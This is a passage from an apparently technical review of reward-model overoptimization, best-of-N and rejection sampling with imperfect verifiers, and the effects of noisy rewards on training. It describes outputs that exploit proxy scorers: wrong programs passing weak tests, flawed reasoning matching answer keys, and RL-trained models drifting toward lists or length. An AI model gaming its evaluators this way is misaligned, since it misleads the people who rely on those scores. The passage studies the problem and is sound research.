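The generator's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because its unfiltered answers were already better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

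In 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gave a law for how gold gain grows with the amount of data. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold gain over all tested values of N grew linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% with a third of them randomly reversed. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

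The same paper proves a limit in a simplified model where the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gold gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches the term that contains M, increasing K further no longer raises the limit. Because K is close to log N − 1, the largest useful N in this model grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

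Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under selection, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Later evidence from training is less supportive. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used AI judges to train story-writing models and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to rate the stories. Training with one judge that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of held-out pairs produced a better story-writing model than training with a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3%. The study did not test whether the same reversal happens with best-of-N.

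### Whether a gold model can replace people

The main objection to this design is that it treats the gold score as correct by definition. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, selecting for length raises both scores, and the measured gap is smaller than the one a human reader would find. In a forum summary of the 2022 paper, its first author, posting as leogao, acknowledged that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and added that this mismatch plausibly contains most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. The riddle is a small example of the mismatch, because the gold model scored the pothole answer slightly higher than the right answer, "A sponge".

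Gold models agree with people fairly well on ordinary outputs. The 8-billion-parameter gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched 75.2% of held-out human choices, which is respectable given that Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other only 69% of the time. But the 75.2% figure does not show how well the gold model judges the unusual outputs that best-of-N picks.

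Eisenstein and colleagues tested more directly whether shared errors hide the problem. They trained small reward models on human preferences, optimized against them, and measured the results with two evaluators: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on that data and was prompted to choose the better response. Under reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgments showed quality falling with further optimization in more cases than the larger reward model's scores did. The team concluded that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can overestimate quality. The same bias could affect Gao and colleagues' results, because their proxies were trained on the gold model's labels and came from the same model family.

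Raychev and colleagues checked their gold judge against a second judge. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories. In seven of eight settings, it gave higher peak ratings to writers trained by judges that output only a verdict than to writers trained by judges that reasoned first. For two of these settings, the second judge, which has 235 billion parameters, compared 80 pairs of stories. It preferred the story from the verdict-only group in 42 of them, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge's ratings imply a win rate of about 75% for that group. The second judge used different criteria and may be noisier, so the check does not settle which writers were better, but it suggests that the gold judge exaggerated the difference. Picking each writer's best version by its gold rating probably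 added to the exaggeration, through the optimizer's curse.

In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated writer began with the same line. A judge that sees one pair of stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, but a person who read several would notice it.

The decline also appears without a gold model. Stiennon and colleagues saw it with human raters, and Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy, measured against an answer key, fall beyond 400 candidates. A gold model can still give the wrong position for the peak and the wrong steepness for the fall, and errors it shares with the model used for selection would usually make both look better than they are.

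### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should make it harder for a bad output to score well. A commenter on the forum summary asked whether ten small reward models would beat one model ten times as large, and leogao guessed that the small models would do a lot worse if trained in the obvious way.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of proxy reward models using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They then combined the proxies' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to their variance.

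An invented example shows how these rules differ. Five proxies all give a good answer 0.8. Four of them give a poor answer 0.2, but a flaw in the fifth makes it score that answer 4. The mean rule picks the poor answer, which averages 0.96 against 0.8 for the good one. Both cautious rules pick the good answer, because the poor answer's minimum is only 0.2 and its mean minus half the variance is about −0.2. If all five proxies shared the flaw, every rule would pick the poor answer.

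With proxies of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 candidates, combining scores raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy. When the team reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, the improvement was about 75%. The gold score declined under the mean when labels were noisy, but never under the minimum or the variance penalty. Four or five proxies gave most of the benefit. The team compared the combined scores with single proxies of the same size, so the result doesn't answer the commenter's question about one larger model.

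Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference labels. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model would share its errors, so they pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. They then trained five reward models from each copy for each task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary data. But on two of the three tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked different outputs from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

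Combining reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than combining ones from the same run. With the largest models on Reddit summaries, the evaluator preferred the selected summary to an unselected one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs.

Combining reward models did not remove every error. After reinforcement learning against a combined score, about half of a chatbot's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims contains few errors. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so taking the minimum score or penalizing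 disagreement could not have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs move far from the training data.

These failures came from reinforcement learning, which moved the generator much further than best-of-N with at most 64 candidates. Both teams' results indicate that combining reward models improves best-of-N, but they do not show that it removes the errors those models share.

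Later work reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of gold scores with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and found that one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other variants, including small add-on modules for a shared model and averaging the parameters of several reward models. Sharing one pretrained model saves most of the computing resources but loses the diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

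### Why the tail of the error matters

Whether strict selection eventually stops working depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true quality plus an independent error and study what happens to accepted outputs as the threshold rises without limit. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of it exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

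If the error has a light enough tail, as a normal distribution does, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted outputs grows without limit as the filter gets stricter. If the error is heavy-tailed, with a much heavier tail than quality, the average falls back to that of the unfiltered generator. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

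To see why, suppose that half of all outputs are correct, and that a correct output scores 1 plus an error while a wrong one scores just the error. To reach a score of 10, a correct output needs an error of 9 and a wrong output needs an error of 10. With standard normal errors, 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as 10, so an output with that score is almost certainly correct. With a heavy tail, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score is only weak evidence that the output is correct. The table gives the chance that an output is correct for four kinds of error.

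| Score | Normal | Laplace (exponential tails) | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | Normal, but twice as spread out for wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | under 0.1% |

*Whether or Where?* proves the general pattern for quality that has an upper limit. With normal errors, best-of-N approaches the best possible quality. With Laplace errors, quality levels off above the average, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality clearly declined when errors had very heavy tails, at all six correlations tested between score and quality. A higher correlation made the decline later and smaller but did not prevent it. With only slightly heavy tails, quality was still rising at 512 candidates,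 so a test on a limited number of candidates cannot rule out a later decline.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL divergence as a safeguard. Kwa and colleagues consider a generator that produces outputs scoring above a very high level t with probability c/t and otherwise behaves like the original generator. These rare outputs raise the average score by at least about c, however large c is. As t increases, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, because under a heavy tail such outputs were not extremely rare from the original. A generator can therefore stay very close to the original and have an enormous average score with no improvement in quality.

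To see whether reward-model errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal, and a search for texts with extreme scores found only modest ones. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed. Selection should then keep improving quality, but Gao and colleagues had seen quality fall. Kwa and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that errors are not independent of quality, though they could not rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

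The last column of the table shows how this could happen. Its errors are normally distributed but larger for wrong outputs, so almost all the highest scores belong to wrong outputs. *Whether or Where?* proves that such errors can make best-of-N worse than picking at random. In one simulated case where selection failed, the score still put 83% of pairs in the right order.

The same paper tested 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers, which avoids the objection to gold models. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The shape of the scores alone did not help identify the exceptions. As a predictor of where a smaller N would help, the spread of a model's top scores had an area under the ROC curve of 0.36, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy, which requires gold labels,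 had an area of 0.97.

All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. One reward model with 7 billion parameters did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32 candidates. For three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, any selection made the programs worse, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. These tests stopped at 32 candidates, so they do not rule out a decline on the other four tasks with the thousands that Gao and colleagues used.

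## 2024: wrong answers that pass the check limit what resampling can achieve

Programs and formal proofs seemed to avoid the faults of reward models, because a computer can run a program or check a proof directly. If the check is reliable, a developer can have a cheap model attempt a problem thousands of times and keep whatever passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling on five sets of problems, with up to 10,000 answers per problem, or 250 for SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported issues in real software projects. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, kept rising over the whole range.

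| Generator | Problems | Coverage with fewer attempts | Coverage with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1 attempt) | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests, competitive programming | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH, mathematics problems | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |

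At the time, the best system that made one attempt per issue solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. For most models and tasks, coverage after N attempts roughly followed exp(aN^b), with a and b constant, so a developer could estimate in advance how much further attempts would raise coverage.

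For code and formal proofs, the team counted coverage as success, assuming the tests or proof checker would pick out the correct answer. The mathematics word problems had no such check, so the team tried three ways of choosing an answer: the most common one, the one a reward model scored highest, and the winner of a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at about 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples on MATH, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%, while coverage rose by more than 15 points. The selection shortfall therefore grew from about 42 points to 57.

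Voting fails here because the extra coverage comes from problems that the generator solves once in hundreds of attempts, and a correct answer that rare never wins a vote. A good verifier could still recognize it. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer to grade-school problems, and the reasoning was correct in over 90% of them.

The automatic checks had faults too. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same code. On 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, they rejected at least one solution known to be correct. Rejecting correct answers does less lasting damage than accepting wrong ones, because it mostly wastes attempts and the generator can write another correct one.

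### The ceiling

Take the filter from the earlier examples, with a base accuracy p of 0.2, a true positive rate T of 0.9 and a false positive rate F of 0.1. Each draw has a chance a = pT = 0.18 of being correct and accepted, and a chance s = pT + (1 − p)F = 0.26 of being accepted at all. The first acceptance comes on draw k, and is correct, with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up over draws 1 to N gives

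success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor a/s is the filter's precision, and the other factor is the chance that the filter accepts at least one of N draws. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula for a system that draws all N candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones. The formula also holds for a system that stops at the first acceptance, because picking at random among the accepted candidates is equivalent to shuffling all N and taking the first accepted one.

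| Draws (N) | Coverage | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | No answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 31.3% | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 53.9% | 23.9% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 65.8% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 69.1% | 30.7% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 69.2% | 30.8% | 0.0% |

With more draws, the success rate approaches the filter's precision, 69.2%, and ten draws already reach 95% of that ceiling. A filter with the same true positive rate that never accepted a wrong answer would succeed 32.8% of the time with two draws and 86.3% with ten. Accepting wrong answers lowers the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points at two draws but by about 20 at ten, so a test with only a few draws per question can easily miss the problem.

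With this kind of filter, success never falls as N grows. It did fall in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, because best-of-N switches to any new sample that scores higher.

The formula describes one question, so a developer has to average it over questions of different difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem in 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

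To test the formula, Iyengar used it to forecast success at up to 8,192 draws per problem. With a simulated filter and 32 labelled samples per problem, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.9 points. A power law, which has no ceiling, was off by 7.6 points when fitted to the same samples. With the real public tests for CodeContests, the formula's average error was 2.1 points and the power law's was 2.8. The gap is small because those tests accept no wrong programs on most problems.

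### How low the ceiling is for weak models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests, and the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. They used the original tests as the filter and the extended tests as the gold label. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, and 1,000 from Command Light, a weak model that often passed no tests. They collected 50 per MBPP task. They left out tasks on which a program could pass the extended tests but fail the original ones, so their filter never rejected a correct program. That left 150 tasks from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP.

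A developer with an unlimited budget can resample until every task has a program that passes the original tests. Accuracy then equals the filter's precision (the share of passing programs that are correct), averaged over tasks. For several weak models, this average was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt and no filter, so no number of attempts would let them match it. The ceiling rose steadily with a model's single-attempt accuracy across several model families.

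The wrong programs had ordinary bugs. One task was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen-6B also converted each number to an integer, and passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another program, by Code Llama 7B, sorted a list of number words but dropped duplicates. Others were correct on small inputs but too slow on large ones.

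Weak tests on particular tasks caused most of the problem. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, less than 90% of the accepted programs were correct, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks. With the same generator, better tests for these tasks would raise the limit on what resampling can achieve.

The extended tests are not a perfect gold label either. If they miss bugs, the true ceiling is lower still. But some task descriptions do not specify what to do in unusual cases, and one group of programs failed because they raised an error for an empty list where the extended tests required them to return an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues expected such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike, but did not test this or check whether models had seen the original tests in training.

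The same team also measured the readability of the accepted programs. They instructed models to follow a naming style, keep lines short, keep functions short, or comment every line, and drew 50 programs per task for each instruction. In every model and on all four measures, programs that passed only the original tests followed the instructions less well than correct programs did. Task difficulty may explain part of this, since a model that struggles with a task could easily both make errors in the code and neglect the style instruction. Either way, a developer who receives a wrong program from this filter will likely find it harder to read and repair.

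### Why stronger models fool the tests more often but are wrong less often

Stroebl and colleagues found a higher "false positive rate" for weak models, but they were measuring the false discovery rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar used the same team's data to calculate the false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it was higher for stronger models. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between this rate and single-attempt accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 result, but the two papers measure different rates.

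Both trends can hold because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. The example below combines the two measured false positive rates with invented base accuracies of 10% and 90%, and assumes every correct program passes the tests.

| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 31% |
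| Wrong but accepted | 13.5 | 31 |
| False discovery rate | 12% | 3% |

The strong model's wrong programs pass about 20 times as often as the weak model's. But the strong model writes 81 times fewer wrong programs for each correct one, so a smaller share of its accepted programs is wrong.

The pass rate is probably higher because models of different strength make different mistakes. A weak model's wrong program often fails on any input, while a strong model's tends to fail only on rare inputs, and a short list of tests contains mostly ordinary ones.

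The low false discovery rate in the last column therefore comes mostly from the generator's accuracy rather than from the tests. Developers usually give stronger models harder tasks. If the strong model's base accuracy fell to 10% on those tasks and the tests still accepted 31% of its wrong programs, 74% of the accepted programs would be wrong. A developer who assumed the 1.5% false positive rate measured on the weak model would expect 12% to be wrong.

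Reward models show a similar effect, but it is easier to correct. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 500 MATH problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to nine, about what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who changes the generator can only measure the error rates again or write better tests.

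### Answers accepted after many attempts

On a single question, draws are independent, so an answer accepted on the tenth draw is no more likely to be wrong than one accepted on the first. Across many questions, however, answers accepted on the tenth draw are more likely to be wrong, because the questions that still have no accepted answer after nine draws are mostly hard.

Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. They explain this with a model that has two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they estimate that 58% of tasks are easy, with a base accuracy of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a base accuracy of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These numbers give the following results for each attempt, as percentages of all tasks.

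| Attempt | Tasks still without an accepted program | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Wrong share of those accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

The tests are equally reliable on every attempt. The share of passing answers that are wrong rises on later attempts only because hard tasks make up 83% of those that reach a second attempt and 97% of those that reach a third.

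This matters most when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose that a correct program scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and returning nothing scores 0. A program is then worth accepting only if its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. In the table, two attempts are best when c = 1, and one attempt is best when c is 2 or 4. If c is above about 5, the developer should not use the model at all.

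The team also calculated the best number of attempts directly from real programs. They took 200 programs per task, shuffled their order 1,000 times, and tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 for a wrong program, treating computing time as free. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. The result varied more at low penalties. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile. The team could not explain the difference. They did not estimate how much harm a wrong program does in practice, which could range from almost none for a bug in a throwaway script to far more than the program is worth for a bug that opens a security hole.

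Human graders have since found the same pattern in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight answers per problem, and a program checked each final answer against a key. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three mathematicians with PhDs then read 100 accepted answers from each group, without knowing each answer's group. An answer counted as wrong if its reasoning was unsound, even though its final result matched the key. Two AI judges graded 1,000 answers from each group.

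| Grader | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% wrong | 35% wrong | 49% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large to be chance. The AI judges found the same trend but, if the mathematicians were right, missed at least half of the errors.

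The errors could be blatant. In a separate example from Llama 3.1 8B, the task is to find 1/b, where b is the decimal part of √2. One answer turns into strings of unrelated words after a few steps, and another is a rambling series of invented identities. Both end with 2.414, which is correct to three decimal places.

Rao and colleagues prove that the expected share of wrong answers keeps rising with the number of attempts, if the filter has the same false positive rate on every problem and accepts every correct answer. A rough version of the calculation treats the observed pass rate as exact. With a 10% false positive rate, about 11% of accepted answers are wrong if half of all answers to a problem pass, 33% if a quarter pass, and 78% if an eighth pass. If only 10% pass, wrong answers alone can account for every acceptance.

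These percentages are much higher than those Brown and colleagues found when they read solutions to grade-school problems. Even on problems the generator solved in at most 10% of attempts, they judged the reasoning correct in 11 of 15 solutions, and three of the other four were for a problem whose answer in the key was wrong. Grade-school arithmetic leaves less room for faulty reasoning that reaches the right number, and the graders may also have applied different standards, so the trend is better established than any particular rate.

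### Wrong answers in training data

When developers train a model on filtered outputs, it also learns from the wrong answers that passed the filter. Stroebl and colleagues conjectured that a weak model with an imperfect filter could not produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model. They did not test this, but later experiments provide relevant evidence.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), which trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems using reinforcement learning that scored each answer relative to others for the same problem. With a set probability, the training swapped passes and failures on every test for a whole group of answers. On 90 other problems with correct tests, the model trained without these errors scored 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. Reversing 5% to 20% of the groups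 lowered the score by less than 0.01 on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by 0.02. From 40% on, the score fell sharply.

Training still works despite this kind of error because the errors cancel out. Reversing all the results in a group exactly reverses the resulting update. If that happens with probability q, the average update still points in the right direction, but at 1 − 2q times its normal strength, or 60% at q = 0.2. The result is also less precise than it sounds, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

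A real filter's mistakes don't cancel in this way, because a test suite with a missing case accepts the same bug every time, whereas the team drew new errors each time a problem came up. Even random errors did more harm when they affected answers or tests separately. Reversing 10% of the verdicts lowered the final score by two to three points, in two training runs each. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted which tests a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then declined while the judge's own ratings kept rising. That judge accepted over 90% of the correct results, but its precision was lower.

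Persistent errors clearly harm training if there are enough of them. Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one of these supposedly wrong keys and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. When they removed those answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again, its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with a correct key, and about the same as when the model was rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. With a key that was 10% wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower than with a correct key.

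The wrong answers in the training data were mistakes the same model had made earlier, and a filter's wrong acceptances also come from the model's own mistakes. Rewarding these mistakes reinforced the model's existing tendency to make them. Training on this data raised the model's accuracy with one attempt but lowered its coverage over several attempts by up to 6.1%. A developer who trains on such data and then relies on resampling would lose some of the coverage that makes resampling useful.

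Ordinary human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions with matching database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Both papers study reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers, whereas the conjecture is about training on a fixed set of accepted outputs. The closest test is again by Rao and colleagues, who collected pairs of accepted and rejected answers and trained models to prefer the accepted ones, over four rounds. Drawing more candidates per problem gives more pairs, but the extra pairs come from harder problems, where more of the accepted answers are wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, going from two candidates per problem to 16 tripled the number of pairs, but average accuracy on five mathematics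 tests fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.8%.

They then replaced 20% of the answers in the key with zero. Llama produced an answer that matched the false key 28.1% of the time with 16 candidates and 4.3% with two. Yet its accuracy after four rounds was higher with 16 candidates, at 19.1%, than with two, at 12.7%. Rao and colleagues attribute the poor result with two candidates to a shortage of usable pairs. In these experiments, then, too little training data did more harm than the extra wrong answers from a larger search.

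## 2025: how the threshold and the score's errors determine accuracy

A developer who resamples until a program passes a test suite faces a fixed ceiling on accuracy, because the suite can only pass or fail each program. A reward model or an AI judge gives a numerical score, so the developer can change the ceiling by requiring a higher score and drawing more samples. In 2025, Dorner and colleagues worked out how much this improves accuracy when every output is either right or wrong. The improvement depends on the ROC curve for each question and, under very strict selection, only on the part of the curve for the highest scores.

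### The ROC curve for one question

When a generator answers one question many thousands of times and a scorer rates every answer, the ROC curve plots the true positive rate T against the false positive rate F for every possible threshold. At the lowest threshold every answer passes, so T and F are both 1 and the point is in the top right corner. Raising the threshold moves the point towards the origin, where nothing passes. As the threshold rises, a useful scorer rejects a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, so its curve lies above the diagonal.

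Each point on the curve determines the accuracy of rejection sampling and the average number of draws it needs. That number is 1/(pT + (1 − p)F), which rises with the threshold. Accuracy depends on the ratio T/F, the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point, so a stricter threshold increases accuracy only if it makes that line steeper.

If the curve is *concave*, meaning that it never gets flatter toward the origin, a stricter threshold never lowers precision. The slope at a given threshold is the rate at which correct answers get exactly that score, divided by the rate at which wrong answers do, so on a concave curve a higher score is never weaker evidence of correctness than a lower one.

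The table covers two invented scorers, A and B, on a question with p = 0.2. Straight lines connect the points of each curve, and both curves are concave.

| Threshold | T (both) | F, scorer A | F, scorer B | Average draws, A | Average draws, B | Precision, A | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Moderate | 90% | 10% | 10% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 69% | 69% |
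| Strict | 50% | 5% | 1% | 7.1 | 9.3 | 71% | 93% |
| Very strict | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 71 | 93 | 71% | 93% |

The moderate threshold gives the same filter as in the earlier examples. At the strict threshold, B accepts a fifth as many wrong answers as A. Going from strict to very strict requires ten times as many samples per accepted answer and does not improve accuracy with either scorer, because T and F shrink by the same factor. Their ratio stays at 10 for A and 50 for B.

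### The limit of stricter selection

Other curves behave in much the same way close to the origin, where a smooth curve is almost a straight line. There T is approximately mF, where m is the slope of the curve at the origin. Putting mF in place of T in the precision formula makes F cancel, which leaves the limit that Dorner and colleagues derive:

precision → mp / (mp + 1 − p)

The strictest possible selection multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the slope, m. At p = 0.2, the odds start at 1 to 4. A slope of 10 raises them to 10 to 4, or 71%, and a slope of 50 raises them to 50 to 4, or 93%. On a harder question with p = 0.02, the same slopes give only 17% and 51%.

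As an exception, accuracy reaches 100% if some threshold accepts correct answers and no wrong ones. Suppose half of the correct answers score higher than every wrong answer. At p = 0.2, one draw in ten is then such an answer, and rejection sampling finds one after ten draws on average. Best-of-N can fail only if none of its N candidates is such an answer. The probability of this is 0.9^N, which is less than 1% for 44 candidates.

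Accuracy can also approach 100% without reaching it at any threshold, if the curve's slope increases without limit toward the origin. This happens when scores are normally distributed and correct answers have a higher mean score than wrong ones but the same spread.

Training against a fixed scorer may face the same limit. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning that rewards an output for clearing a threshold and penalizes the model for moving away from the original generator. They prove that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal trained model produces outputs with the same probabilities as rejection sampling. Real training may not reach this ideal. With no penalty, a model that always gives the same wrong answer earns the full reward if that answer clears the threshold.

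### Rejection sampling against best-of-N

Best-of-N has no threshold, so its accuracy depends on the whole ROC curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the curve is concave, best-of-N is never more accurate than rejection sampling with a threshold that uses N draws on average. The table gives both methods' accuracy for the two invented scorers.

| Average draws | Rejection sampling, A | Best-of-N, A | Rejection sampling, B | Best-of-N, B |
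|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 37% | 33% | 37% | 33% |
| 4 | 69% | 50% | 70% | 52% |
| 8 | 71% | 64% | 87% | 72% |
| 16 | 71% | 70% | 93% | 86% |
| 64 | 71% | 71% | 93% | 93% |

At four draws, rejection sampling beats best-of-N by 18 to 20 points. Best-of-N discards an excellent candidate when a batch of four contains two, and returns a poor one when the batch contains nothing better. Rejection sampling stops as soon as a good candidate appears and uses the saved draws on runs that begin with poor candidates.

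This intuition can be made exact. Best-of-N returns each output with the same probability as a version of rejection sampling that picks a new random threshold for each run. The threshold's score rank follows a Beta(N − 1, 2) distribution, and this version uses exactly N draws on average. When the curve of accuracy against the average number of draws is concave, each extra draw adds less accuracy than the one before, so a mixture of lenient and strict thresholds is less accurate than the single threshold with the same average number of draws. Dorner and colleagues' proof applies the same principle, Jensen's inequality, to an equivalent expression.

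Best-of-two and rejection sampling differ in accuracy even with a perfect scorer. At p = 0.2, best-of-two is correct 36% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the two candidates is correct. Rejection sampling can reach 40% with the same average of two draws by accepting every correct answer and just enough wrong ones, chosen at random, to keep that average.

As N grows, the output that best-of-N selects almost always comes from the very top of the score range. The random thresholds that describe best-of-N all become very strict, and its accuracy approaches the same limit as for rejection sampling, mp/(mp + 1 − p). The choice of method therefore matters most with a moderate amount of compute.

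The comparison assumes that rejection sampling can stop early. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) also studied systems that draw a fixed batch, where stopping early saves nothing. They found that rejection-type rules are preferable when selection is allowed to change the generator's output probabilities only a little, and best-of-N when it is allowed to change them a lot.

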